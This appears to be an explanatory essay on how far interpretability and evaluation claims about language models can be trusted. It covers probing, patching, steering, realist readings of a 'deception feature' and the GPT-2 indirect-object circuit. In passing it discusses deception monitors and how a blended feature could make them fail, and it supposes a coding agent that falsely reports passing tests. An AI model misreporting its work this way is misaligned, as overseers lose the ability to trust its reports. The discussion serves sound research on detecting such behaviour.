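# Trusting interpretability and evaluation claims about AI systems whose internals cannot be verified directly

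## Opaque models and the kinds of claim made about them

Interpretability research and model evaluation are the two main ways of finding out what an artificial neural network is doing and what it will do next. Interpretability researchers study the numbers inside a trained model and try to work out what they represent and how they produce the output. Evaluators give the model tasks and infer its abilities or tendencies from the answers, mostly without examining its internals. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, publish claims of both kinds. Customers, regulators and other researchers then have to decide how much to believe these claims, with no authoritative source to check them against.

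### What the numbers leave out

A model is only a file of numbers and a fairly short program that runs it. The program cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by fixed numbers, called weights, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear function. The last layer gives a probability for every token that might come next. The program picks one, appends it to the text and starts again. The lists that each layer computes are called its activations, and unlike the weights, they change with every prompt.

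An automatic procedure, not a programmer, sets a model's weights. It adjusts them a little at a time so that the model gets better at predicting a very large body of text, and further training adds habits such as refusing to help with a crime. The developer knows this procedure in full but knows much less about the model it produces. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compare the researcher's position to that of a physicist who knows the fundamental particles and forces perfectly and can measure and move single atoms at will. Researchers can observe a network exactly and repeat experiments on it perfectly, but they still lack an account of how it does what it does.

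A single artificial neuron illustrates the gap between having a model's numbers and being able to describe what they do. Suppose the neuron has two inputs, each 0 or 1, both with a weight of 1, and outputs 1 if the weighted sum exceeds a threshold of 1.5. The two weights and the threshold specify it completely. The description "it outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1", the logical operation AND, is justified because anyone can check it against all four possible input pairs. If the threshold were 0.5, the right description would be OR. Anyone who has a language model's file has all of its numbers too, but nobody has a comparable description of what the model as a whole does, and there are far too many possible inputs to check a proposed description case by case.

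Doing the sums by hand would not supply the description either. At one multiplication a second, a person would need some 3,000 years to get a single token out of a model with 100 billion weights. Even then, the work would yield a trace. Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, makes the point with image classifiers: someone with the weights could follow every neuron's response to a new picture, predict the label correctly, and still not know why the network gets the picture right or how much each neuron contributed. She separates three things a person can know about a program:

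- Functional transparency is knowledge of which algorithm the program carries out.
- Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code realises that algorithm.
- Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, including the hardware and the input data.

Having one of these does not guarantee having another. A complete log of activations provides much of the run transparency for one prompt. Neural networks fall short on functional transparency, though even there Creel distinguishes the learning algorithm from the algorithm the network learned, and the developer wrote only the first. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe the same gap using the vision scientist David Marr's levels of analysis: researchers know the implementation (the matrix multiplications) but not the algorithm or the representations it works on. They add that an explanation is faithful to the model's behaviour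 if it gives the same outputs, but is faithful to the computation only if its intermediate steps also match the model's.

### Opacity through lack of access

All of this holds for a developer's own staff, who can open the file. Most other people can use the model only through a website or a programming interface, while its weights and activations stay on the company's servers. Creel deliberately sets aside opacity that comes from concealment to focus on the kind that skilled people face even when nothing is hidden from them.

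The two problems need different remedies. A company can end the concealment by publishing the weights, as some do, but outsiders will then understand the model about as poorly as the company's researchers do. A good explanation found inside the company helps outsiders only as far as they can check it or have reason to trust the people who found it. *Seeing without knowing*, an article on holding algorithms to account, criticises the assumption that seeing a system means knowing how it works and being able to govern it. A reader of a claim about a closed model therefore has to ask both whether the evidence would be sufficient if all of it were public and whether anyone independent has seen it.

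### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Claims about models also differ in strength, and a classification by the computer scientist Judea Pearl helps to distinguish them. *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference with Reflections on Machine Learning* (Pearl, 2018) sorts causal questions into three levels, usually pictured as the rungs of a ladder. Association concerns what an observer can infer about one thing from seeing another, intervention concerns what happens if somebody changes something, and a counterfactual concerns what would have happened in an observed case if something had been different. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on when interpretability findings generalise, applies the ladder to refusal. Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests, and some users write "jailbreaks", prompts worded to get round that training.

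At the level of association, a researcher collects prompts, notes whether the model refused or complied with each, and records the activations at one layer. She then trains a probe, a small classifier that predicts the label from those activations, and tests it on new prompts. If the probe does well, p(y | h) differs from p(y), where h is the activations and y is the outcome, so knowing the activations changes the probability of refusal. This result justifies the claim that refusal is decodable from this layer, but not that the layer computes refusal, or even that the model represents refusal there. Refused prompts tend to be about certain topics, and the probe may be detecting the topic instead. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following earlier philosophical work, treat such a correlation as one of three conditions for calling a pattern of activations a representation.

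A probe can decode information from a model's activations even when the model makes little use of it. Joshi and colleagues describe how a probe could tell a word's part of speech from the activations of BERT, an older language model, with over 97 per cent accuracy. Later researchers found that probes of similar capacity could also learn randomly assigned labels with no linguistic content, so part of such a score can come from the probe memorising labels. When others removed the information that the part-of-speech probe relied on, BERT predicted text almost as well as before.

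Removing information in this way is already an intervention, a deliberate change made to see what follows. Researchers can intervene on the prompt, on the activations, on features learned from the activations, or on the weights. Three operations on activations come up constantly. Ablation disables a component, often by setting its activations to zero. Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations. Patching copies activations from one run of the model into another, and its effect is often given as a fraction:

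recovery = (patched score − corrupted score) / (clean score − corrupted score)

Suppose the score measures how strongly the model leans towards refusing. It is 4 on a harmful request (the "clean" run) and −2 on a harmless variant (the "corrupted" run). If copying one layer's activations from the clean run into the corrupted run raises the score to 1, the patch has recovered half the difference.

A successful experiment of this type shows that p(y | do(h = h′)), the chance of refusal when the experimenter sets the activations to h′, differs from the ordinary chance. This supports the claim that intervening at this layer changes refusal under the tested conditions. Asiaee (2026) explains in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* that these conditions are a stated set of inputs and a stated set of interventions. The reported figure is an average over both, so changing either set changes the claim.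 For example, an explanation may hold when the experimenter swaps a tenth of its variables between runs but fail when she swaps half. The experiment also does not show that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism, since other components might produce the same change and the model might still refuse without this one.

Probing generally cannot replace intervention, however much of it is done. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, distinguish three levels of causal question, about observations, interventions and counterfactuals. They prove that in almost all causal systems, data from one level cannot settle all the questions at a higher level without some knowledge of the causal structure from elsewhere. Joshi and colleagues note that, in practice, a probe can score well on a direction in activation space even though steering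 along that direction does not reliably change behaviour.

The counterfactual rung concerns a single event, such as what change to the activations would have made the model refuse a particular jailbreak that worked. An average effect does not settle this. Suppose steering raises refusals from 20 to 60 in every 100 prompts. Of the 80 prompts the model used to answer, it must now refuse at least 40, and it could refuse as many as 60 if steering also made it answer all 20 it used to refuse. So, based on the average alone, the chance that steering would have stopped a jailbreak drawn from those 80 is anywhere between 50 and 75 per cent. A drug trial could not get beyond such a range because, as Pearl observes, nobody can re-run the patients who took the drug to see how they would have fared without it.

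Anyone with the weights can re-run a network, though, so the ladder needs some care here. Joshi and colleagues give the standard recipe for answering a counterfactual question. In their example, a model continues "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the question is whether it would have continued with "Rome" if layer 5 had held the activations it computes for "The Colosseum is in". The recipe is to infer from the observed run the background factors that shaped it, replace the activations, and compute forward with the background held fixed. In their view, ordinary patching performs only the middle step, and counterfactual claims remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision.

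That verdict looks too strong for claims about the raw numbers. Asiaee and *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) both treat a simple network as a causal system with no internal randomness, whose only outside variable is the input. Holding the prompt fixed therefore holds the background conditions fixed. Bareinboim and colleagues themselves remark that anyone who has the mechanisms can answer any causal question by simulating them. A chatbot, however, usually picks each token by a random draw. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) states the general rule that a counterfactual requires all randomness to sit in separate source variables, which for a chatbot means recording the draws and reusing them. Given the weights, the complete prompt, the draws and an exactly specified change, one can calculate whether the model would have refused.

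Joshi and colleagues have a stronger case when the claim is in words that people care about, such as "the jailbreak worked because the model failed to register that the request was harmful". No entry in the file is labelled "registers harm", so researchers have to justify translating that phrase into particular activations. It is hard to establish whether the evidence can single out one translation (identifiability) or fits several (underdetermination). Researchers also have to specify what stays fixed when those activations change. The usual method overwrites a neuron's value and leaves everything computed before it unchanged. *The Tangled Web They Weave* instead changes the input and lets the unchanged network recompute everything. Both are ways to test what would have happened if the neuron had been different, but their results may differ.

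Published papers often word their claims more strongly than their methods support. In a pilot survey, Joshi and colleagues judged that roughly half of the claims they sampled could be read this way.

### Forecasts of behaviour in deployment

People deciding whether to release or buy a model usually want to know whether it will refuse certain requests once the public is using it. This is a forecast, which has no rung on Pearl's ladder, and the usual evidence for it is an evaluation. The evaluator runs the model on a set of test prompts and reports, say, the share it refused. She may also reword the prompts to see whether the answers change, which is an intervention on the input, but her result is still about the prompts she used and others like them.

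Users will send inputs that differ from those on which a claim was tested. This difference is called distribution shift, and it can invalidate claims of every kind. Sullivan (2022), in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, describes a network that outperformed dermatologists at telling melanoma from healthy moles in new images, but was accurate only on light skin because of its training data. Joshi and colleagues collect failures in language models, including probes that fail on new kinds of text and edits to a model's stored facts that revert when the question is paraphrased. Pearl argues that coping with such changes requires a causal model of the environment, since a surface change in the data does not reveal which underlying mechanism has changed. Claims about refusal face an added difficulty because people who write jailbreaks search for wordings on which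 the training fails, so the prompts that arrive after release drift towards the model's weak points.

This is why even a flawless answer on the counterfactual rung gives little support to a forecast. It covers one run of the model on one prompt, and next month's prompts may never produce the activations it concerns. A successful forecast also gives little support to a claim about mechanism. If a released model keeps refusing 99 in 100 harmful requests, the forecast was good, but the record doesn't show which computation produced the refusals. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare relying on such a record to believing an oracle because of its past successes, without having an explanation.

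Those grounds can be good enough for some purposes. Sullivan compares the melanoma network with an about equally opaque one, built by roughly the same method, whose makers claimed it could tell people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. Doctors have independent evidence that a mole's appearance helps show whether it is cancerous, but the supposed link between face and orientation is scientifically disputed, and people have used similar theories to justify racism and eugenics. She concludes that evidence from outside a model can make up for much of its opacity, and that more evidence is needed when an error would do more harm. Sullivan is writing about what scientists can learn about the world from such models, but her point also applies to predictions about the models themselves. Predicting that a chatbot will never give usable help with a weapon takes far more evidence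 than the few hundred test prompts that may be enough to predict it will stay polite to customers.

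## Realist and instrumentalist readings of a claim about a model's internals

Suppose a researcher tells a chat model to answer some factual questions honestly and to lie about others. She records the activations h at one layer and finds a direction v that separates the two kinds of answer. The projection v·h (the sum of the products of their matching entries) is high when the model lies and low when it is honest, even on topics she left out of the search. Adding a multiple of v to the activations makes the model give more false answers, and subtracting it has the opposite effect. She writes that "this model has a deception feature", where a feature is a direction in activation space that stands for a concept.

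A realist takes that sentence literally, to mean that the model represents deception, uses the representation when it deceives, and did so before anybody looked. An instrumentalist takes it to mean only that v is useful for predicting and changing what the model does. Joshi and colleagues use the same example to separate two standards for an explanation. An explanation is ontologically faithful if it describes what is really there, and instrumentally adequate if it serves the purpose at hand. They think interpretability researchers often implicitly claim faithfulness while demonstrating only adequacy.

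Philosophers of science have long had this argument about atoms and electrons, and several of their positions carry over.

### Success as a sign of truth

The best-known argument for realism comes from Hilary Putnam, who held in the 1970s that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. By the same reasoning, it would be a strange coincidence if v had nothing to do with how the model deceives, because v separates lies from honest answers on topics the researcher never used to find it, and manipulating v changes the model's behavior.

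The best reply is that success has explanations other than truth or coincidence. The researcher may have tried every layer and many directions, and reported the one that worked. Or v may track something that accompanied lying in her prompts, such as the instruction to lie. Durán's *Beyond transparency* (2025) discusses a case of this kind. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on about 1,850 identity photographs to distinguish people who had been convicted of crimes or were wanted for them from people with no convictions. It scored 0.954 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. To check that it hadn't just memorised the photographs, they retrained it with random labels, and its accuracy fell to 48 per cent. So the original network had probably found a real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán argues that this still doesn't justify believing, from someone's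 face, that they are a criminal.

The no-miracles argument fairly strongly supports the claim that v tracks something that differs between these two sets of prompts, but it gives much less support to the claim that this difference is deception.

Larry Laudan's 1981 paper *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* uses historical examples to argue against inferring that a theory is true from its success. It cites theories that worked well for a time although their central terms, such as phlogiston and the ether, referred to nothing. The conclusion usually drawn, called the pessimistic induction, is that today's successful theories will probably fail in the same way. Interpretability has a short history, but the word "feature" has already changed meaning several times. Joshi and colleagues list its uses. Researchers first looked for concepts in single neurons, then found that one neuron often responds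 to several unrelated things. Many now look for directions in the activations, units that a second network learns from them, or nodes in a circuit. A pessimist would expect the "deception feature" to be redescribed or dropped in a few years.

Realists answer that anyone who relies on the induction dismisses the evidence for a present theory without examining it. That seems right as far as it goes. What happened to earlier features is a reason to start out doubtful about v, but good tests of v could outweigh it. However, Lyons, in *Scientific Realism*, reads the historical cases in Laudan's paper as bearing on whether anyone can justifiably believe that successful theories are approximately true, not as the basis for a forecast. This version is harder to answer, because interpretability already has its own counterexample in the part-of-speech probe, which scored highly on information that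 BERT hardly used.

### When nothing is hidden

In constructive empiricism, which Bas van Fraassen set out in 1980, accepting a theory means believing only that it is right about everything observable. A physicist can accept electron theory, work with it every day, and stay neutral on whether electrons exist. Musgrave's *The ‘Miracle Argument’ For Scientific Realism* calls constructive empiricism the leading contemporary version of the view that science might be true but need not aim at truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism* defines realism as recommending belief in both the observable and unobservable parts of the world. On van Fraassen's approach, the researcher could keep using v without saying whether the model has a concept of deception.

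Neural networks fit awkwardly into this debate because the distinction between observable and unobservable things matters very little for them. Anyone with the weights can print every activation, and v clearly exists, since it is a list of numbers that the researcher wrote down. A realist and an instrumentalist could see every activation for every prompt and still disagree about whether "deception" is the right description of what the model does with v·h.

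Constructive empiricism also commits the researcher to more than it seems to. A theory is empirically adequate in van Fraassen's sense only if it is right about all observable events, including those nobody has observed yet. If the researcher accepts "v·h rises when the model deceives" as empirically adequate, she takes no position on what the feature is, but she is committed to the claim holding for every deception the model will ever attempt. To be cautious about scope as well, she would have to say something like "v·h was higher for the lies in my test set", which is true but of little use in deciding whether to release the model.

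### Levers, structures and patterns

Ian Hacking argued in 1983 that people should be convinced electrons exist by their use as tools. Physicists spray them onto a tiny niobium ball to change its charge, and it would be odd to do that while doubting that electrons exist. Steering looks similar, because the researcher uses v to make something else happen. But Hacking's test was meant to settle whether a thing exists, and v's existence is not in question. He was a realist about entities and much more cautious about the theories that describe them. By his standard, steering is a good reason to believe that v can be used to change the model's behavior, but it leaves open whether v is deception.

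Joshi and colleagues make a similar objection in causal terms. Steering identifies a way to control the model's behavior, but the direction may mix several concepts, other directions may work as well, and the added vector may act by a route that the model doesn't normally use. For instance, adding v might produce more false answers by disrupting the model's recall of facts rather than by making it deceptive. To support the stronger claim, they ask for evidence that v works across different kinds of prompt, affects little else, and combines with the rest of the computation as the concept should.

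John Worrall proposed structural realism in 1989 to keep the no-miracles argument while accepting Laudan's history. He pointed to what survives when scientists replace a theory. Augustin Fresnel believed that light was a vibration in an ether. Physicists gave up the ether but kept his equations for how much light a surface reflects, which also follow from Maxwell's later theory. In *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, Culcu (2025) summarizes this as a distinction between mathematical structures, which last, and theoretical entities, which scientists often abandon. A structural realist about v would believe in the relations, for example that lies and honest answers separate along a line, and that another training run of the same model produces the same separation with different numbers. They would leave open what the line is. Culcu also classified five machine-learning papers by the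 position they imply and found no structural realism among them, but such a small sample, classified by one person, is very weak evidence about the field.

An old objection to structural claims is that they are too easy to satisfy. The mathematician Max Newman pointed out in 1928, against an earlier version by Bertrand Russell, that any collection with enough members can be arranged to have any given structure. The same is true of activations if researchers can read them however they like. Goedecke gives an extreme example in *AI interpretability has the same problems as philosophy of mind*. The sequence 0, 0, 0, … "encodes" the prime numbers if one picks out the right positions, but then the information about the primes comes from the choice of positions. This is why researchers keep probes simple. A structural claim about v has content only if they fix the permitted ways of reading the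 activations before they look.

Daniel Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) takes a middle position. He was writing about beliefs, which may not match any particular part of a brain but still let people predict each other remarkably well. Dennett counts a pattern as real if it can be described more briefly than by listing all the data, even if the description has some errors. Goedecke sets this view alongside others in the debate about belief and maps them all onto concepts in AI models. The views range from thinking that each concept has its own representation in the weights to expecting a better theory to replace talk of concepts altogether. v does well by Dennett's standard, because a few thousand numbers and a threshold predict whether the model is lying without following billions of weights.

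Goedecke worries that the pattern may come from the tool used to find it rather than from the model. A mind-reader who knew German could learn to detect a pattern in Goedecke's brain whenever he saw a German verb, even though he can't recognise one himself. He therefore distrusts any pattern until somebody has strengthened or weakened it and watched the behaviour change. The researcher did that with v. But Dennett also allowed that two people could find different patterns in the same data, each with its own errors, and that there might be no deeper fact about which was right. This is harder to accept about a safety monitor than about a friend's beliefs, because two patterns that agree on every test may disagree on the first case that matters.

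### Two codes for the same data

This difficulty is called underdetermination, and a small example shows how it arises. Let s be the value of a speech signal at some instant and m the value of a music signal. As with any sound wave, either can be negative. A code turns the pair (s, m) into two "units", and a decoder turns the units back into the pair. Here are two codes:

- The separate code has units (s, m), so the first unit is speech and the second is music.
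- The blended code has units a = (s + m)/√2 and b = (s − m)/√2. Its decoder computes s = (a + b)/√2 and m = (a − b)/√2.

Both codes reconstruct every pair perfectly, so no measure of reconstruction error can favour either one. Suppose s = 3 and m = 1, and the first unit is switched off. In the separate code this gives (0, 1), which removes the speech and leaves the music unchanged. In the blended code, the units a and b start at about 2.83 and 1.41. Setting a to 0 makes the decoder return (1, −1), so some speech remains and the music changes sign. Switching off the first unit is therefore a different experiment under each code, and a researcher who had seen only the blended code would describe that unit's role differently from one who had seen only the separate code.

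There are far more than two such codes. Joshi and colleagues state the general point for any encoder r and decoder q. Take any invertible transformation t, apply its inverse after the encoder and t itself before the decoder, and the two cancel:

q(t(t⁻¹(r(x)))) = q(r(x))

Every choice of t gives a new set of units with exactly the same reconstruction error.

Researchers often try to break the tie by preferring sparse codes, in which few units are active at once. A common way to do this is to add up the absolute values of the units and penalise a large total. With s held at 3, the totals are:

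| (s, m) | Separate code: units and total | Blended code: units and total | Lower total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3 and 0: 3.00 | 2.12 and 2.12: 4.24 | Separate |
| (3, 1) | 3 and 1: 4.00 | 2.83 and 1.41: 4.24 | Separate |
| (3, 2) | 3 and 2: 5.00 | 3.54 and 0.71: 4.24 | Blended |
| (3, 3) | 3 and 3: 6.00 | 4.24 and 0: 4.24 | Blended |

So the penalty selects speech and music if recordings mostly contain one or the other. If the two usually occur together at similar strength, as in songs, it selects the blend, and adding more songs to the data strengthens that result. If s and m vary independently around zero on bell curves of equal width, a plot of the data looks the same from every angle, and the average total is identical for both codes, however many recordings the researcher collects. Even when one code clearly wins, the penalty shows only that it is the sparser of the two. It is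 a further assumption that the system that produced the data works with sparse variables.

An equivalence class is a set of hypotheses that the available evidence can't tell apart. If the evidence is perfect reconstruction, the class in this example contains every invertible remix of s and m. A quantity is identifiable if it has the same value for every member of the class. The reconstructed pair is identifiable, but what the first unit stands for and the effect of switching it off are not. If speech and music mostly occur apart and sparsity therefore favors the code that separates them, the class shrinks to that code, up to swapping its units, flipping their signs and, unless the method fixes the scale, rescaling them. Then "one unit is speech and the other is music" is identifiable, but "unit one is speech" still isn't.

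New kinds of evidence can also shrink the class. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. Learned features can often be told apart with data in which one varies without the other. Joshi and colleagues describe a method that compares pairs of texts and provably recovers the concepts that changed between them, up to order and scale. But if sentiment and topic always change together in the pairs, the method can't recover either one separately. They see such results as closer to structural realism than to belief in hidden entities, because what is established mathematically is the structure that every member of the class shares.

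### Trust from a track record

Someone who has given up on finding the one true description may still want to rely on v. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, offer a justification that doesn't require looking inside. They were writing about computer simulations, which run through too many steps for anyone to check. Their starting point is reliabilism, Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if the process behind it tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman's illustration is an espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine makes another good cup likely tomorrow, whereas a good cup from a bad machine was luck. Durán and Formanek's version, computational reliabilism, says that people are justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable, and they name four sources of evidence that it is:

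- Verification and validation check that the program solves its equations correctly and that the results match measurements.
- Robustness analysis checks whether differently built models give the same result.
- A history of successes and failures shows how the techniques have done before.
- Expert knowledge guides the assumptions and the range of acceptable results, though Durán and Formanek call it rather weak by itself.

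Most of this also applies to v. The researcher can validate v·h against known lies, see whether other methods find the same direction, and look up how earlier probes fared. She can't do verification, because there are no equations for deception that her probe is supposed to solve. Robustness also needs care. Durán and Formanek describe two simulations of a flu epidemic, one of individual Italians and the other of populations linked by travel. The simulations predicted nearly the same timing for the epidemic's peak, and their figures for the share of people infected differed by 5 to 10 per cent. That agreement is good evidence because the simulations were built so differently. Two probes trained on the same instructed lies would share any flaw in those lies, so their agreement would be much weaker evidence.

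Durán later extended the account to machine learning and made clear that by reliability he means more than a good record. He says he prefers to treat reliability as a propensity, a tendency to give true results over a suitable range of cases if they arise, although *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) describes computational reliabilism as a frequentist view. On this reading, the record is evidence for the tendency and can mislead. Durán counts Wu and Zhang's face classifier as unreliable despite its excellent record.

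Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, is more sceptical of track records. He agrees that scientists can be justified in relying on neural networks, but not by past accuracy alone. Training often produces many networks that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently in use. Real data also contain more rare and extreme cases than a test set is likely to include. He then asks whether networks could be trusted in the way people trust scientific instruments or human experts. Seventeenth-century astronomers trusted telescopes without knowing how lenses magnify, but a physical process connected the image to the sky. Simulations rest on principles that somebody understands, and experts can give reasons that colleagues can examine. Duede thinks networks offer none of these, so their reliability needs a new kind of justification, which he expects to come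 from experiments on the networks themselves.

A probe is slightly less vulnerable to Duede's objection than the networks he discusses, because it reads activations that the model actually computed. In that respect it resembles the telescope. But the step from v·h to the word "deception" was learned from examples, so his objection applies fully to that step.

The main limit of a track record is that it covers only conditions like those already met. Durán and Formanek acknowledge that a reliable process is likely to be reliable again "in a similar situation", and that a method that has done well in one domain may fail in a completely different one. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* raises this objection about AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Experimenters had determined about 170,000 protein structures by 2020, and by 2024 AlphaFold had predicted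 more than 200 million. Most of these predictions can't be checked against a measurement or a general theory of folding, so the usual indicators of reliability are missing where the system is most useful. The paper still accepts that AlphaFold is reliable enough to use, and even that it produces scientific knowledge. A deception probe's results are harder to check. A laboratory can pay to determine one of the unknown protein structures, but there is no agreed procedure for establishing that a model deceived its users without being told to.

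Sullivan uses the term "link uncertainty" for a lack of scientific evidence connecting a model to what it is supposed to be about. Such evidence existed for the melanoma network but not for the network that guessed sexual orientation. For v, the uncertain link is between lies told on request and the deception that people worry about. Evidence that requested and unrequested deception use the same mechanisms would reduce this uncertainty, but more precise measurements of v·h on the same prompts would not.

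### What each reading predicts on new prompts

Everyone described so far expects the same results on the researcher's own test set, but they disagree about what to expect in new situations. Suppose the developer turns the model into a coding agent, which writes and runs programs with little supervision, and it reports that all tests passed even though one had failed and it had a record of the failure.

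| Reading of "this model has a deception feature" | Prediction for the coding agent |
|---|---|
| Realism | v·h is high during the false report, and subtracting v makes such reports rarer |
| Constructive empiricism | The same readings and effects, if one accepts the claim as empirically adequate |
| Entity realism | Subtracting v changes the agent's behaviour, but v·h need not track deception |
| Structural realism | Some direction separates deceptive from honest reports, possibly not v |
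| Real patterns | v·h is a better guide than guessing, with errors |
| Computational reliabilism | v·h is right about as often as before, if this counts as a similar situation |
| Shorthand for the test results | None |

The last row is the safest position, but it doesn't help the developer. A company that sets an alarm on v·h in its coding agent assumes that one of the positions above the last row is correct, whatever its staff think about whether features are real. Researchers who favour pragmatic interpretability and judge their methods by results on proxy tasks make the same kind of assumption. Joshi and colleagues respond that a proxy supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would pass the proxy but fail the real goal.

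The realist takes the biggest risk, and the two-code example shows how the realist could be wrong. Suppose the model separately tracks i, the intention to mislead, and f, the falsity of what it is saying. In the researcher's prompts, the two always occurred together. Lies had i = 3 and f = 3, honest answers had 0 for both, and a method that prefers sparse codes would have returned the blend (i + f)/√2. This blend is 4.24 for every lie and 0 for every honest answer, so it separates them perfectly. But it would be 2.12 both for an agent that misleads with a true statement (i = 3, f = 0) and for one that makes an honest mistake (i = 0, f = 3), so no alarm threshold could flag the first without also flagging the second.

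If v stood for intention alone, v·h would be 3 for the misleading truth and 0 for the honest mistake. The researcher can therefore test the realist claim before release by collecting true but misleading answers and honest errors, and comparing v·h on the two. If the values are equal, she has found a blend and should rename her feature. If v·h is higher for the misleading answers, she can reject that rival explanation, but v·h might still be responding to the instruction to lie, which was present in every lie she used. To rule that out, she needs lies that nobody asked for and a way to know that they are lies.

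## What intervening on the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 proved

GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The right answer is the indirect object, which in sentences like this is the name that occurs only once. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, attributed most of this ability to a circuit of 26 attention heads. Almost all their evidence comes from interventions, the middle rung of Pearl's ladder. Other researchers have retested the circuit several times, which makes it a good case for learning what claims such evidence can support.

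### How patching found the heads

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, 144 in all. Attention heads are the only parts of the model that move information from one token to another. At each token, a head computes a list of numbers called a query and compares it with another list, called a key, from that token and each earlier one. Tokens whose keys match the query get more weight, and the head adds a weighted mix of information from these tokens to the current token's activations. A head "attends to" the tokens it weights most.

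Wang and colleagues measured performance by subtracting the logit of the repeated name from the logit of the correct one, where logits are the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities. Across 100,000 generated sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the correct name 99.3 per cent of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John" (e^3.56 ≈ 35).

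They then searched backwards from the output with a form of activation patching that they call path patching:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on an altered one with three unrelated names, so that no name repeats, and record every head's output.
2. Run the original again with one head's output taken from the altered run and all other heads frozen at their original outputs.
3. Record what the chosen target, such as another head's query, would now be.
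4. Run the original once more with only that target changed, and see how far the logit difference moves.

Freezing the other heads isolates one head's direct effect on the target. When the target was the final output, intervening on three heads sharply lowered the logit difference, and intervening on two others raised it. Wang and colleagues then traced which heads fed the queries of those first three, and which heads fed those in turn, and ended with seven classes of heads.

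| Class | Heads | Role according to Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 3 | Attend to the correct name from the last token and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Attend to names in the same way but lower their scores |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Turn the name movers' attention away from the repeated name (S is for subject) |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | Signal, at the second "John", that the name has occurred before |
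| Induction heads | 4 | Give the same signal by another route |
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Pass information about the first "John" to the next token, where induction heads use it |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Copy names when the name movers are out of action |

Patching shows that a head matters, but showing what it does takes separate evidence. For the name movers, Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would write if it attended perfectly to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens over 95 per cent of the time, compared with under 20 per cent for an average head. For the S-inhibition heads, they patched in outputs from sentences that changed where the repeated name first stood, which name it was, or both. The resulting logit difference was roughly 2.31p + 0.99t. Here p is 1 for the original position and −1 for the reversed one, while t is 1 for the original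 name, 0 for a random one and −1 for the other name in the sentence. Reversing only the position should give −1.32, a preference for "John", and they measured −0.99. This suggests that these heads mostly carry information about the repeated name's position.

Later descriptions differ on the circuit's size. The appendix to *Interpretability in the Wild* lists 26 heads by layer and number, but the abstract on the paper's conference page gives 28. Lin and Liu (2026) write in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* that Wang and colleagues patched 10.

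### Three tests of the circuit

Wang and colleagues wrote F(M) for the whole model's average logit difference and F(C) for the average when only the circuit C is working. They switched off the other heads by mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average over sentences with three different names. They did not ablate the MLP layers, which process each token separately. Those layers matter too, because the model failed at the task when they disabled all but the first.

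- **Faithfulness** requires F(C) to be close to F(M). The gap was 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87 per cent of the model's score.
- **Completeness** requires the circuit and the model to deteriorate alike. For every set K of circuit heads, removing K from both should leave |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| small.
- **Minimality** requires every head to contribute. For each one there should be some set of other heads whose removal makes the loss of this head noticeable.

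Completeness tests for redundancy. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits and needs only one of them. Either alone is perfectly faithful, but if a researcher has found only one and removes its components from both her circuit and the full model, her circuit can no longer do the task, while the model performs as well as before.

The 26 heads passed the completeness test when K was chosen at random or was a whole class of heads. They failed when a greedy search picked heads one at a time to make the gap as large as possible, and the gap reached 3.09 out of 3.56. Every head passed minimality, though some had an effect of only about 1 per cent of the original score. Wang and colleagues tried a simpler circuit of 13 of the heads. It came within 0.1 of the model's score, closer than the full circuit, but it was much easier to show by random removals that it was incomplete.

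The circuit also led to a successful prediction. If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, repeating both names should confuse it. Wang and colleagues inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day", and the model then preferred the wrong name 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. When they inserted the already repeated name instead, the rate was 0.4 per cent. They concede that somebody could have found these examples without the circuit, but the successful prediction is still better evidence than another high score on the original sentences.

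By this point, the patching had shown that changing these heads is enough to change the output. It had not shown that the model needs them to answer correctly or that they are the only mechanism, and the greedy search had already made the second claim doubtful.

### Heads that compensate

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by disabling all three name movers. They expected the model to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent because other heads wrote the correct name instead. They kept the eight with the largest effects, a cut-off they call arbitrary. The name movers therefore account for much of the result in a normal run but are not necessary for it.

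They guessed that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. Dropout can't be the whole explanation, because in 2023 Tom McGrath and colleagues disabled layers of a 7-billion-parameter model trained without it, and later layers typically restored about 70 per cent of the lost effect. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares this self-repair to experiments on zebra finches. Temporarily silencing a song region of the brain disrupts singing at once, but after a permanent lesion the birds recover. In both cases the measured effect depends on the part removed and on how the rest of the system responds.

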